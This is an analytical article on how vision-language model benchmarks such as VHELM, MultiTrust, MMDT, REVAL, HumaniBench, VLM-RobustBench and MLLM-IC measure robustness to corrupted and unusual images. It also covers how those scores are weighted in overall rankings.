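The ability to follow a format should have its own column. When it is scored under robustness, a reader can't tell whether a model misread unusual pictures or read them correctly and answered too fully. Format-following is still useful to measure, because a developer who needs one-letter answers has good reason to avoid a model that writes paragraphs.

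### Poor photographs count as visual perception

VHELM contains many poor photographs, but they are in VizWiz, which the team assigned to visual perception rather than robustness. Blind people took the VizWiz photographs and recorded a spoken question about each one, such as "What is the expiration date?" They couldn't easily check the focus, framing or lighting, so many of the pictures are blurred or cut off part of the object. These pictures are the closest VHELM comes to the image corruptions that ordinary users produce.

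In the first version of VHELM, Lee and colleagues noted that all six models scored lower on VizWiz than on VQAv2, and suggested that the questions might be unusually difficult. Most models in the larger run also scored lower on VizWiz. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 77.5% on VQAv2 and 61.3% on VizWiz, a gap of 16 points, while typos lowered its score by only two. Claude 3 Opus fell from 75.0% to 45.2%.

These gaps aren't robustness drops, because the two datasets have different questions as well as different photographs, and VizWiz has no sharp copies of its blurred pictures. Reading a date off a package is hard even in a good photograph. Still, VizWiz belongs in the robustness column at least as much as Bingo does, and moving it there would change the results. GPT-4o's August version beats Gemini 1.5 Flash by more than five points on VizWiz but trails it by almost six on Unicorn.

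VHELM also puts hallucination tests under different aspects. POPE asks whether particular objects are in a picture, including absent objects that often appear in similar scenes, and VHELM counts it as visual perception. VHELM counts part of Bingo, another hallucination test, as robustness. MultiTrust would probably put Bingo's leading questions under truthfulness, which includes errors caused by misleading input, but VHELM has no truthfulness aspect.

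VHELM acknowledges that "identifying an aspect of a scenario is not exact", and gives the example of rewriting a question in African American English, which tests both fairness and robustness. It counts dialect questions such as "Where is da horse?" towards fairness and misspelled questions such as "Where is tjhe horse?" towards robustness. On VQAv2, the August version of GPT-4o scored 78.4% on the dialect questions and 78.7% on the misspelled ones. A-OKVQA appears under four aspects, depending on whether its questions are unaltered (knowledge), misspelled (robustness), in dialect (fairness) or translated (multilinguality).

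Any other classification would also have overlaps. The VizWiz scores are more useful than the robustness grade for comparing models that will be used with poor photographs, because the grade mostly reflects how models handle typos, odd pictures and misleading prompts.

### The leaderboard since 2024

The first version of VHELM had no robustness scenarios. Version 2 added the four described here, and they have probably stayed the same since. Stanford CRFM, the centre that runs HELM, gives a single list of tests for version 2.0.0 and later in its guide *Reproducing Leaderboards*. The centre could have edited that list since, but the software's release notes, as copied in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of helm*, mention no new robustness scenario for VHELM, though one later release includes unspecified "improvements to VHELM". The current documentation, Stanford CRFM's *VHELM (Vision-Language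 Models)*, still lists the same nine aspects.

It is harder to say which newer models have official scores. According to the release notes, the software gained support for GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5, Claude 4 and Llama 4, among others. This means that people can run tests on these models, but Stanford may not have published VHELM results for them. The maintainers record leaderboard releases in a separate log. The 22 models evaluated in 2024 remain the firm basis for comparison.

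The VHELM team called the suite a "living benchmark" and hoped to keep adding datasets and models. But HELM, including VHELM, went into maintenance mode on June 1, 2026, and Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy* rules out new evaluations on the leaderboards. Volunteers still fix significant bugs and accept code for notable new models and scenarios. Anyone who wants a VHELM robustness score for a current model can run the four scenarios themselves, although some tests may break as outside companies change their services or withdraw models.

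## Which other trustworthiness suites corrupt images?

Unlike MultiTrust and VHELM, at least three general-purpose suites from 2025 (MMDT, REVAL and HumaniBench) corrupt their images. Corruption makes almost no difference to any model in REVAL, but in HumaniBench it reduces some models' correct answers by nearly half.

### MMDT

*MMDT* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, ICLR 2025), short for Multimodal DecodingTrust, follows the text-only suite DecodingTrust. It grades models on safety, hallucination, fairness, privacy, adversarial robustness and OOD robustness, with different tests for models that read images and models that generate them. Image generators take text as input, so their OOD test rewords the prompt, for example into Shakespearean English. Only the image-reading models receive corrupted images, and all the figures below are for them.

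Since existing collections of unusual images may not be new to web-trained models, Xu and colleagues altered the pictures themselves. They started with photographs from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, and made two kinds of change:

- three corruptions from the ImageNet-C recipe (zoom blur, Gaussian noise and pixelation), at severity 3 out of 5
- three painting styles (Van Gogh, oil and watercolour), which an AI image editor applied

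The test has 960 questions, 240 each on recognising objects, counting them, judging their positions, and identifying attributes such as colour. Each task has 40 questions per corruption. The models also answer the same questions with the original pictures, so MMDT can report a robustness drop.

These are the results for the seven models, averaged over the four tasks:

| Model | Clean images | Corrupted images | Drop from corruption | Drop from painting styles |
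|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.5% | 50.6% | 11.9 points | 7.7 points |
| Llama 3.2 | 59.2% | 41.9% | 17.3 | 10.4 |
| InternVL2 | 58.5% | 37.7% | 20.8 | 14.0 |
| CogVLM | 56.7% | 50.8% | 5.8 | 2.6 |
| GPT-4V | 50.8% | 34.2% | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| LLaVA | 49.4% | 39.2% | 10.2 | 10.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 46.3% | 36.0% | 10.2 | 8.3 |

CogVLM and GPT-4o differ by only one question out of 480 on corrupted images. GPT-4o scored almost six points higher on the uncorrupted images, so its score dropped twice as much.

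Zoom blur did the most damage, lowering accuracy by an average of 21 points across the seven models, compared with 13 for pixelation and 6 for noise. Noise did not lower GPT-4o's accuracy. Each figure is based on only 160 questions per model, but the ranking is clear enough.

Corruption lowered GPT-4o's accuracy more at counting objects (from 44.2% to 22.5%) than at recognising them (from 80.0% to 69.2%). Xu and colleagues suggest that small objects become hard to make out. This difference is a good reason to distrust MultiTrust's lenient naming test.

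GPT-4V lost some points because it declined to answer some questions about badly distorted pictures, and it scored zero on counting under zoom blur. MultiTrust left GPT-4V's refusals on X-rays out of its average, so the same behaviour lowers a robustness score in one suite but not in the other.

All these drops are probably larger than an ordinary user would see, because of how Xu and colleagues chose the questions. They ran three other open models on a larger set and looked for questions those models got right with the original picture and wrong with the altered one. Suppose a model takes a 1,000-question test, and blur makes it fail 40 questions it would otherwise have got right. Its accuracy falls by four points. On a test of only those 40 questions, its accuracy falls by 100 points. A second model's drop on the 40-question test will usually be between these two, depending on how often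 it fails the same questions.

Results from the bigger, unselected set support this. The three open models lost between 0.4 and 9.6 points per corruption on that set, or about four on average, while the seven models in the table lost about 13 on the selected questions. Selection probably explains much of the gap, though it may not explain all of it because the models are different. The selected questions are useful for comparing models on hard cases, but they are a poor guide to how often blur will cause a mistake. They may also be unfair to any model that resembles the three used for selection.

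The adversarial test uses its own images and questions, and a model that does badly on corrupted images doesn't necessarily do badly on adversarial ones. InternVL2 had the largest drop from corruption but scored slightly higher on adversarial images (84.9%) than on clean ones (83.7%). LLaVA lost 19.3 points to the attacks, about twice what it lost to corruption. As in MultiTrust, the attackers prepared the images using other models, so a direct attack on InternVL2 might well succeed.

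MMDT's out-of-distribution average gives corruptions and painting styles equal weight. GPT-4o averages 51.7%, which Xu and colleagues describe as a drop of about 16%. This drop is relative to its clean score and equals just under ten percentage points. The main results don't combine the six aspects into one number, and no model ranks first on all of them.

### REVAL

*REVAL* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models, all open except GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. (This is not the Zhang team behind MultiTrust.) Its more than 144,000 questions cover 11 topics. Five come under "reliability": perception, hallucination, adversarial attack, typographic attack and image corruption. The other six come under "values": bias, morality, toxicity, jailbreaking and two kinds of privacy risk.

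A typographic attack adds misleading text to an image, such as the word "taxi" on a photograph of a bus. Many suites either don't test this or count it as a safety problem. REVAL reports the three threats in separate columns, so a reader can look up the corruption results without having to separate them from an overall robustness score.

REVAL takes its corrupted images from *Dysca* (2024), a benchmark of computer-generated images with clean, corrupted, typographic and adversarial versions. Dysca's 20 tasks include recognising animals, food, landmarks, films and clothing. REVAL bases its perception score on 28,217 questions with clean images and its corruption score on the same number with corrupted images, so subtracting the corruption score from the perception score gives the robustness drop.

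Corrupting the images barely changed the scores. GPT-4o went from 75.7 to 75.5, and Zhang, Yuan and colleagues report changes of less than 1% for all models. That slightly understates the changes, since MiniCPM-Llama3-v2.5 lost 1.3 points and BLIP2-OPT-7B gained 1.6, but these are still small. Typographic attacks did far more harm, lowering GPT-4o's score by 19.4 points and Gemini's by 16.8.

Ignoring the images can't be the general explanation for such stable scores. *Dysca* reports that models given the questions without the images did about as well as random guessing. GPT-4o scored far above that, so it must have been using the corrupted images. BLIP2-OPT-7B, however, was often close to chance even on clean images, so its score had little room to fall.

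There are better explanations for REVAL's small drops. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that corruption matters less when the original image is high-resolution. Many of the tasks also concern something large and distinctive, such as a famous landmark, which stays recognisable in a poor picture. MMDT's results on counting suggest that the drops would be larger if more of REVAL's questions depended on small details. Corruption that is too mild will also leave almost any model's score unchanged.

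REVAL's overall score is the plain average of its 11 topics, so corruption has a weight of about 9%. But each model's corruption score is nearly the same as its perception score, so including corruption mostly counts perception a second time.

### HumaniBench

*HumaniBench* (Raza, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) uses about 1,500 photographs from news sites, most of them showing people, to test 15 models on seven "human-centric" principles: fairness, ethics, understanding, reasoning, language inclusivity, empathy and robustness. The robustness test covers only image corruption, using Gaussian blur, motion blur, Gaussian noise, JPEG compression, and coarse black-and-white specks that hide parts of the picture. Each model gets the same prompts with the clean and corrupted images.

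The score is neither accuracy under corruption nor the robustness drop, but the share of its clean accuracy that a model keeps:

retention = accuracy on corrupted images / accuracy on clean images

GPT-4o answered 65.85% correctly with clean images and 40.80% with corrupted ones, so it retained 62% of its accuracy (40.80 / 65.85). Across the 15 models, this share ranges from 54% for Aya-Vision-8B to 78% for LLaVA-v1.6.

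These five show how much the choice of measure matters:

| Model | Clean images | Corrupted images | Points lost | Retention | Published robustness rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 87.5% | 67.4% | 20.1 | 77.5% | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93.8% | 70.0% | 23.8 | 74.6% | 7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60.4% | 39.0% | 21.4 | 64.6% | 3 |
| CogVLM2-19B | 54.0% | 34.5% | 19.5 | 63.9% | 15 |
| GPT-4o | 65.9% | 40.8% | 25.1 | 62.0% | 9 |

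Which of the 15 models is most robust depends on the score. Qwen has the highest accuracy on corrupted images, CogVLM2 loses the fewest points, and LLaVA has the highest retention.

Raza, Narayanan and colleagues define the robustness score as retention, but their published ranks in the last column don't follow it. Qwen is second on retention but seventh in the ranking, and CogVLM2 is seventh on retention but last in the ranking. Sorting by accuracy or points lost doesn't reproduce the published order either. The team also measured robustness gaps between social groups, and perhaps the ranking includes these. Until the difference is explained, the clean and corrupted accuracies are safer to use than the ranks.

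HumaniBench ranks models overall by averaging their ranks on the seven principles, so robustness counts for one seventh of the average. GPT-4o is first overall despite ranking ninth on robustness.

Raza, Narayanan and colleagues conclude that open models are generally more robust than proprietary ones. Their results support this only for LLaVA, Qwen and Google's Gemma 3, which retained 71%. The other ten open models retained between 54% and 65%, no better than GPT-4o and Gemini. The test also included only two proprietary models, which makes a general claim about them hard to support.

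LLaVA and Qwen may also lead partly because of the kind of task. HumaniBench takes the images for its corruption test from its visual-grounding task, in which the model locates a described person or object. LLaVA and Qwen were far ahead of the other models at grounding, and they are also far ahead on the clean images in the corruption test. GPT-4o beat both at answering questions about whole scenes.

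HumaniBench also counts "uncertain" and refusals as wrong answers, so it gives no credit for caution about a badly blurred picture.

### GPT-4o in all three suites

GPT-4o is the only model that clearly appears in all three sets of results, though perhaps not in exactly the same version:

| Suite | Clean images | Corrupted images | Share of clean score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| REVAL | 75.7 | 75.5 | 0.2% |
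| MMDT | 62.5 | 50.6 | 19% |
| HumaniBench | 65.9 | 40.8 | 38% |

How much corruption hurts GPT-4o depends on the suite. The three suites use different pictures and corruptions, and MMDT selected questions that were easy to spoil. That selection can't fully explain the differences, because the largest loss is in HumaniBench, which didn't choose its questions that way.

GLM-4V-9B, an open model, ranks very differently in two of the suites. In REVAL it has the highest score of all 26 models on corrupted images, 81.95, and loses only 0.14 points. In HumaniBench its accuracy falls from 54.75% to 29.85%, and only Aya-Vision retains less. A good corruption score in one suite is therefore weak evidence of how a model would do in another, and even weaker evidence of how it would do on a user's own photographs.

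Newer models have since replaced nearly every model in these tables. The problem with the tests remains, because the same choices of picture, question and severity would affect a 2026 model's results too.

### A proposal from 2026

*A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, September 2026) describes a plan for a more systematic test but includes no model results yet. Its lead author, Shaina Raza of the Vector Institute in Toronto, is also the lead author of HumaniBench.

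The suite covers eight dimensions: capability, robustness, safety, fairness, transparency, governance, oversight and efficiency. Its robustness test for multimodal models applies Gaussian noise, blur, compression and typographic attacks to images, each at three severities, and compares the results with those for the clean images. A separate test removes either the image or the text. Removing the image should reveal whether a model gives much the same answers without it.

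The framework puts adversarial pressure under safety and ordinary changes under robustness. This sensible division would have prevented much of the confusion in MultiTrust's robustness grade. Typographic attacks are an odd exception, since someone has to write the misleading words on purpose. They could lower a model's score even if the model handles blur and noise well.

Raza, Radwan and colleagues report the eight dimensions as a profile, with a confidence interval for every score. They set no default weights for combining the scores into a total. An evaluator who needs a single number for a particular decision has to choose the weights before seeing the scores, and justify them. If a suite has no suitable test for a dimension, the profile shows "N/A" rather than zero. Applying the same rule one level lower, to corruption itself, would make the gap in MultiTrust and VHELM obvious.

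### How common are corruption tests?

A suite's headings don't reliably show whether it corrupts images. MultiTrust, for example, covers robustness but doesn't corrupt images. The comparison table in *HumaniBench* gives both MultiTrust and VHELM a tick for robustness. The one in *REVAL* has a separate column for image corruption, where MultiTrust and the five other benchmarks listed with it all get a cross.

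TrustGen, the suite in *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025), has a robustness section for vision-language models, as well as for text-only models and image generators. *A Survey on Multimodal Benchmarks* (2024) describes another suite, MLLMGuard, as a bilingual safety evaluation with five dimensions. These descriptions don't establish that either suite tests models on blurred or noisy pictures, so the comparison below covers only the five suites with clearly described image tests and published scores.

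| Suite | Synthetic corruptions | OOD images | Adversarial images | Text perturbations | Clean baseline reported | Composite score published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiTrust (2024) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only for untargeted attacks | Yes |
| VHELM (2024) | No | Yes | No | Yes | Only for typos | Yes, within each aspect |
| MMDT (2025) | Yes, 3 types | Yes, painting styles | Yes | Only for image generators | Yes | Within aspects only |
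| REVAL (2025) | Yes | Yes, as part of perception | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| HumaniBench (2025) | Yes, 5 types | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Three of the five suites corrupt images, and all three are from 2025. Five suites found by searching are too few for a reliable percentage, but real corruption tests are evidently neither standard nor rare. These three suites also report clean baselines, so readers can calculate whichever score is more useful.

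The tests are still limited. MMDT uses only three of ImageNet-C's 75 settings. Testing at a single severity can't show whether a model fails gradually or suddenly as the image gets worse. Neither MMDT nor HumaniBench simulates fog, frost or snow, so even the few real photographs in MultiTrust and VHELM are better evidence of how models handle bad weather.

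## Do these scores show how a model copes with corrupted images?

These scores probably show only a little about how a model copes with corrupted images. One way to check is to compare the robustness scores from MultiTrust and VHELM with results from benchmarks that test only image corruption. Of these, VLM-RobustBench has the widest range of corruptions at different levels of severity, and MLLM-IC scores many abilities separately.

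### VLM-RobustBench

VLM-RobustBench applies 42 of its 49 alterations at three severities and the other seven, such as turning the picture upside down, at a single setting. In the latest version, Saxena and colleagues test 15 models from five families, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. The detailed figures below come from an earlier version and cover nine open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters.

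Each model answers 869 questions from MMBench, a general test of visual understanding, and 532 from the university-level MMMU-Pro. Removing the images lowers accuracy by 47 points on MMBench but only 12 on MMMU-Pro, so corruption has much more room to lower accuracy on MMBench.

The most harmful alteration on MMBench was enlarging the picture sixfold, which cost every model between 26 and 34 points. Turning the picture upside down cost 10.3 points on average. The three InternVL3.5 models show how differently corruptions behave as they get stronger:

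| Corruption | Mild | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlargement | 3.8 | 17.6 | 30.6 |
| Elastic distortion | 0.8 | 7.9 | 26.3 |
| Pixelation | 0.6 | 1.6 | 13.0 |
| Shot noise (grain) | 3.3 | 6.0 | 12.4 |
| Frosted-glass blur | 9.8 | 8.3 | 7.1 |
| JPEG compression | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The figures are average robustness drops on MMBench, in percentage points.

Saxena and colleagues conclude that visual severity is a weak predictor of difficulty. This holds between corruptions, since mild frosted glass lowers scores far more than strong JPEG compression. Within a single corruption, severity is a better guide. On MMBench, the rank correlation between severity and the drop in score is 0.71 (1 means that a stronger setting always causes a larger drop, and 0 means no relationship). On MMMU-Pro it is only 0.34, but most drops there are tiny and a single question changes the score by 0.19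 points, so chance could easily change their order. Drops of more than ten points on MMBench were also much more common at the strong setting (38 of 378 combinations of model and corruption) than at the mild one (2 of 378).

Unlike the other corruptions, frosted glass does less harm as the severity rises. The effect usually swaps neighbouring pixels and then blurs the result. Here the severity setting controls the blur, so a higher setting may smooth out some of the scrambling.

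The damage from enlargement is also surprising, because enlarging a photograph needn't remove any detail. Saxena and colleagues suggest that resizing disturbs the small patches into which most of these models divide an image. The cause may instead be a later step, such as software cropping or shrinking the image before passing it to the model. Either way, the problem matters in practice because apps often resize pictures. Li, Wang and colleagues built *Res-Bench* to test resolution specifically, with 14,400 samples across 12 resolutions, because existing evaluations overlook it.

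Longer reasoning doesn't solve the problem. On clean MMMU-Pro images, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 35.2% and its reasoning version scored 50.0%. With the strongest enlargement, both scored between 26% and 27%, so the benefit of reasoning had almost disappeared.

### MLLM-IC

*Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models Against Image Corruptions* (Qiu, Kan and colleagues, 2025) introduced MLLM-IC, a benchmark that covers 40 types of corruption and 34 model abilities. Each corruption has five levels of severity. Where a setting has no natural maximum, the strongest level is set so that people can still recognise the picture.

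On a reduced version of the benchmark, 11 models averaged 65.0% accuracy on clean images and 60.1% on corrupted ones. Blur lowered accuracy the most, to an average of 55.1%, followed by compression at 56.2%. Weather effects lowered it much less, to 61.9%, and geometric changes such as rotation less still, to 63.9%.

The separate ability scores show differences that an overall score hides. With corrupted images, GPT-4o scored 75.7% on questions about the scene as a whole but 57.8% on recognising objects and their parts. LLaVA-1.5-7B, a much older and smaller model, scored 67.6% on recognising objects and parts. If that result also held for blurred factory photographs, GPT-4o would be a poor choice for picking out parts in them, though it might describe the overall scene well.

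Qiu and colleagues also found that, for one model, DeepSeek-VL, increasing blur from the lowest to the highest severity reduced accuracy by 25% at recognising objects and parts and by 17% at judging positions. In a later paper, *Revisiting Visual Corruptions in LVLMs* (2026), the same group found that shape and texture corruptions cause different kinds of failure, which is another reason to report them separately.

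MLLM-IC and VLM-RobustBench report different results for compression, which was nearly harmless to Qwen and InternVL models in VLM-RobustBench. The two benchmarks use different models, questions and compression settings, so these results don't necessarily contradict each other. Their results for weather are more similar. In VLM-RobustBench's tests on MMBench, no weather effect at any severity was among the five most harmful corruptions for any of the nine models.

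Weather photographs are the only robustness images in MultiTrust and VHELM that are close to natural corruption. If real weather affects models as synthetic weather does, those photographs cover one of the easier kinds of corruption. A model could do well on all of them and still fail on a blurred photograph of a label.

### What the suites would have missed

MLLM-IC shows why matched clean images matter. GPT-4o and LLaVA-1.5-7B scored almost the same on its corrupted images, at 62.2% and 62.7%. On the clean images, GPT-4o scored 70.5% and LLaVA 66.6%, so GPT-4o lost 8.3 points and LLaVA only 3.9. MultiTrust's OOD images and VHELM's unusual pictures have no clean counterparts, so neither suite could measure this difference. Making matched pairs isn't especially difficult, and *R-Bench* (2024) also tests models on reference and distorted versions of its images.

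A tester needs graded severities to see where a model starts to fail. Pixelation lowered the InternVL models' scores by only 1.6 points at the medium setting but by 13 at the strong one. A test that stopped at medium would have missed the larger drop, and one that used only the strong setting would have made ordinary pixelation look dangerous. MultiTrust and VHELM don't grade their images by severity.

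Another problem is that the questions are easy. In MultiTrust, 19 of the 21 models named the main object in 85% to 97% of the weather photographs. Scores on VHELM's unusual pictures are lower but also close together, with all 11 GPT and Gemini models between 79.6% and 88.6%.

A weak model can also score well if the test is easy. Otter, an early open model, named the main object in 87% of the weather photographs in MultiTrust's object-naming test. In MLLM-IC, it answered only 40.5% of the questions correctly when the pictures had weather effects, and 44.9% when they were clean. Otter did badly mainly because it was bad at the questions even without weather effects, and MultiTrust's test was too easy to show this.

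Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Corruption Robustness of LVLMs*, looked for questions that distinguish between models. They took about 4,000 questions from six existing benchmarks, corrupted the pictures in 19 ways at five severities, and tested three small models on them. For a large proportion of the questions, the models gave nearly the same answers however the picture was corrupted. Some of these questions are presumably too easy and others too hard, and a model may be able to answer some without the picture. Sui and colleagues kept 849 of the more informative questions and tested 13 other models on them.

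Qwen2.5-VL had the highest accuracy on clean pictures, 66.7%, and also the largest drop, 11.5 points. Falcon2-VLM started at 44.1% and lost only 4.0 points. Qwen2.5-VL was still the most accurate of the 13 models after corruption, at about 55%, so its large drop is no reason to prefer Falcon2-VLM for poor photographs. As in MMDT, the choice of questions inflates the drops, but it also reveals differences that would be smaller in a test full of uninformative questions.

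### Ranking the same models both ways

There seems to be no published study that ranks the same models by a trustworthiness suite's robustness score and by a corruption benchmark. Three models appear by name in both MultiTrust and MLLM-IC:

| Model | MultiTrust: stylised images | MultiTrust: weather only | MLLM-IC: clean | MLLM-IC: corrupted | MLLM-IC: drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 90.0% | 94% | 65.9% | 58.9% | 7.0 points |
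| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 89.7% | 91% | 66.6% | 62.7% | 3.9 |
| Otter | 79.7% | 87% | 44.9% | 41.6% | 3.3 |

MultiTrust ranks mPLUG-Owl2 first, LLaVA second and Otter last, the reverse of the ranking by robustness drop. Its ranking is closer to the one by accuracy under corruption, which also puts Otter last but puts LLaVA ahead of mPLUG-Owl2. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, and only three weather photographs separate the top two in MultiTrust. The table does show that the suite's ranking need not hold on other measures of how models handle corruption.

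*Dysca*, the source of REVAL's corrupted images, comes closer to a proper comparison. It tests 26 models on corrupted images and measures how much each model's scores vary across 51 image styles. In its published results, robustness to corruption and consistency across styles have a rank correlation of about −0.4, so the models that corruption hurt least tended to score somewhat less consistently across styles.

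I wouldn't read much into steady scores across styles. A model that guesses on everything will also score steadily, without being accurate on unusual images. Corruption also made very little difference to any model's score, as in REVAL. This is probably partly because Dysca removed some of the harder corruptions that left people unable to judge an image's content and style.

A better study would run perhaps 40 current models on MultiTrust's OOD tasks, VHELM's robustness scenarios and a set of matched clean and corrupted images. The questions about the matched images should include counting and reading small text, and the corruptions should vary in severity. The researchers could then compare each suite's ranking of the models with the rankings by accuracy under corruption and by robustness drop.

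They would also need to check whether a suite's robustness score predicts anything about accuracy on blurred images that an ordinary clean-image test doesn't. Better models tend to do better on most tests, so the score might predict that accuracy simply because it reflects general ability. Even with forty models, the result would be quite uncertain, since an observed correlation of 0.5 would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.7.

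### The case for the suites

The unusual images in MultiTrust and VHELM arguably test something that synthetic corruptions miss. A blur filter changes a picture by a known rule, and a developer can train a model on the same filter. A tattoo of a dog or an infrared scan requires the model to apply what it knows to a different kind of picture. MultiTrust's sensor images may also have exposed a serious weakness that blurring ordinary photographs would not reveal. Of the seven kinds of sensor image, models did worst on driving scenes, averaging 35.9 out of 100.

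Synthetic corruption also only approximates real corruption. Qiu and colleagues compared real motion blur with an artificial version, using a standard measure of the distance between two sets of images. The distance was 15.9 between real and artificial blur, and 22.9 between real blur and sharp pictures. They consider the artificial blur a faithful approximation, but 15.9 is still a substantial distance, and the comparison covers only one corruption at one severity. It also doesn't show whether models make the same mistakes on real and artificial blur. Sui and colleagues acknowledge that their own synthetic corruptions may not fully capture real-world damage.

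These are good reasons to keep the unusual images, but they don't justify leaving out corrupted ones, because a user can't infer much about how a model handles blur from its performance on tattoos.

The other defence is that a more thorough test needs far more answers. VLM-RobustBench tests each model under 135 conditions, counting the clean images and the test without images. With 1,401 questions, that comes to about 189,000 answers per model, even though it uses only a fifth of each question set. MultiTrust's two OOD image tasks need about 1,600. A suite that also has to cover privacy, fairness and safety can't reasonably collect more than a hundred times as many answers for one part of robustness.

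A suite doesn't have to run all 133 settings. The reduced version of MLLM-IC has 8.4% of the original questions and cuts the time for DeepSeek-VL from 75 hours to 6.3 on the same eight graphics cards. Qiu and colleagues report that the overall trend stays the same. A suite could also use an even smaller test. With 500 questions, testing five corruptions at three severities, plus the clean originals, would take 8,000 answers per model.

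Choosing the five corruptions is the difficult part. Blur and resizing are strong candidates because they did so much damage in these benchmarks, and compression is worth including because it is so common. The questions need as much thought. *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?* (Cheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) points out that corruption can cause errors in reading text and distort a document's structure. A suite for people who photograph receipts should therefore ask for the total as well as what the picture shows.

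## How much weight does image robustness get in an overall ranking?

Image robustness gets very little weight. MultiTrust and VHELM include no synthetic corruptions, so these have no effect on the score. Unusual images account for about 7% of the overall score in MultiTrust-X and probably about 5% in VHELM. Photographs taken in bad weather account for roughly 0.6% in each.

These are nominal weights, the shares that the formula assigns. A component's effective weight, its real influence on the ranking, also depends on how widely the models' scores on it vary.

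### The shares in MultiTrust's formula

The overall score in MultiTrust-X is the plain average of the ten sub-aspects. GPT-4V's ten scores, for instance, add up to 782.79, and Zhang and colleagues give its overall score as 78.28. Each sub-aspect therefore has a nominal weight of one tenth. Two of the three tasks in the OOD sub-aspect use unusual images, and one sixth of the images in one of those tasks are weather photographs:

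unusual images = 2/3 × 1/10 = 6.7%

weather photographs = 1/6 × 1/3 × 1/10 = 0.6%

Robustness as a whole has 20%, which splits evenly between unusual images, adversarial images and text.

In the 2024 results of Zhang and colleagues, CogVLM did best on the weather photographs, naming the main object in 97% of them, and Claude 3 did worst, with 76%. That 21-point gap makes a difference of 0.12 points in the overall score.

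A new corruption test wouldn't necessarily change the overall ranking much, because a task's weight depends on how many other tasks share its sub-aspect. The test would make up 2.5% of the overall score as a fourth OOD task, or 9.1% as an eleventh sub-aspect. In MMDT, one of the suites that do corrupt images, the seven models' scores on corrupted images spanned about 17 points. A spread of that size would move the overall score by at most 0.4 points if the test were a fourth OOD task, or 1.5 points if it were its own sub-aspect. Neighbouring models in the lower five sixths of the MultiTrust-X ranking are about one point apart on average, so adding the test as an OOD task would rarely change a model's place.

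### Equal weights with unequal influence

If every model gets the same score on a test, the test can't affect the ranking, whatever its nominal weight. The more the scores differ, the more the test matters. The three OOD tasks have equal nominal weights but very different spreads:

| OOD task | Lowest score | Highest score | Spread | Largest effect on the OOD score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stylised images | 79.7 | 94.2 | 14.5 points | 4.8 points |
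| Sensor images | 30.3 | 57.7 | 27.4 | 9.1 |
| Unusual text | about 53.5 | 91.7 | about 38 | about 13 |

The sensor images have almost twice the influence of the stylised ones, and the text task has more than either. (The lowest text score, Otter's, follows from its OOD score and its two image scores.)

The text task can reverse the order of two models in the overall out-of-distribution (OOD) score. LVIS-Instruct4V, an open model, beat InstructBLIP by about three points on average over the two image tasks, but its overall OOD score was lower (64.16 against 74.08) because of the text task.

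Spreads depend heavily on the best and worst models, so a more direct check is to leave a component out and rank the models again. Doing this for the 25 models in places 6 to 30 of the MultiTrust-X ranking gives the following results:

| Sub-aspect left out | Nominal weight | Models that change place | Largest move |
|---|---|---|---|
| OOD robustness | 10% | 10 of 25 | 1 place |
| Adversarial robustness | 10% | 17 of 25 | 5 places |
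| Privacy leakage | 10% | 19 of 25 | 5 places |

Robustness affects the MultiTrust-X ranking mainly through the adversarial tests. GLM-4v-9B, for example, would fall from sixth place to tenth without its adversarial score. Removing the out-of-distribution (OOD) score would only make five pairs of neighbouring models swap places, whereas removing the privacy-leakage score would move CogVLM up five places and LLaVA-RLHF down five. The leakage scores span more than 60 points, from 9.27 to at least 69.98, while the OOD scores span about 24.

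A low effective weight would be appropriate if all the models handled unusual images equally well, because there would be no difference for the ranking to reflect. But the scores on stylised images are close together at least partly because the task is so easy. A harder task would probably affect the ranking more, even with the same formula.

Another option is to rescale every test to have the same spread. This would bring effective weights closer to the nominal ones but also magnify differences due to chance, so a lead of three pictures on the 100 weather photographs could start to look important.

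### VHELM's mean win rate

VHELM doesn't average the scores themselves. *VHELM* defines a model's win rate on a scenario as the probability that it outperforms another model chosen at random. With 22 models, each has 21 rivals:

win rate on one scenario = number of rivals beaten / 21

mean win rate = average of the win rates over all scenarios

This lets VHELM combine percentages with marks from 1 to 5, which it couldn't sensibly average directly. VHELM uses the same method to rank the models within each aspect and on the overall leaderboard.

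The published robustness scores give these win counts for three versions of GPT-4o:

| | GPT-4o (May 2024) | GPT-4o (August 2024) | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 with typos | 21 | 19 | 13 |
| A-OKVQA with typos | 21 | 20 | 16 |
| Unicorn (unusual images) | 12 | 14 | 13 |
| Bingo (misleading questions and pictures) | 16 | 17 | 21 |
| **Mean win rate, all four** | 83% | 83% | 75% |
| **Typo tests only** | 100% | 93% | 69% |
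| **Unicorn and Bingo only** | 67% | 74% | 81% |

For the May version, the calculation is

(21/21 + 21/21 + 12/21 + 16/21) / 4 = 0.83

### GPT-4o's 100% in robustness

*VHELM*, by contrast, reports an "unparalleled 100% win rate across all scenarios in robustness" for the May version of GPT-4o. A model can reach 100% only by beating every other model on every scenario included in the score. GPT-4o did that on the two typo tests, but nine models beat it on Unicorn and five on Bingo. The paper's own introduction lists robustness among the areas where GPT-4o does less well than other models.

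The 100% most likely comes from the typo tests alone, which would mean that unusual images had no weight in the figure. This is an inference from the scores, and the figure could instead be left over from an earlier run, for example. Checking schema_vhelm.yaml, a configuration file that the program summarising the results takes as an input, should settle the question. Stanford CRFM lists this file for version 2.0.0 of the leaderboard and later.

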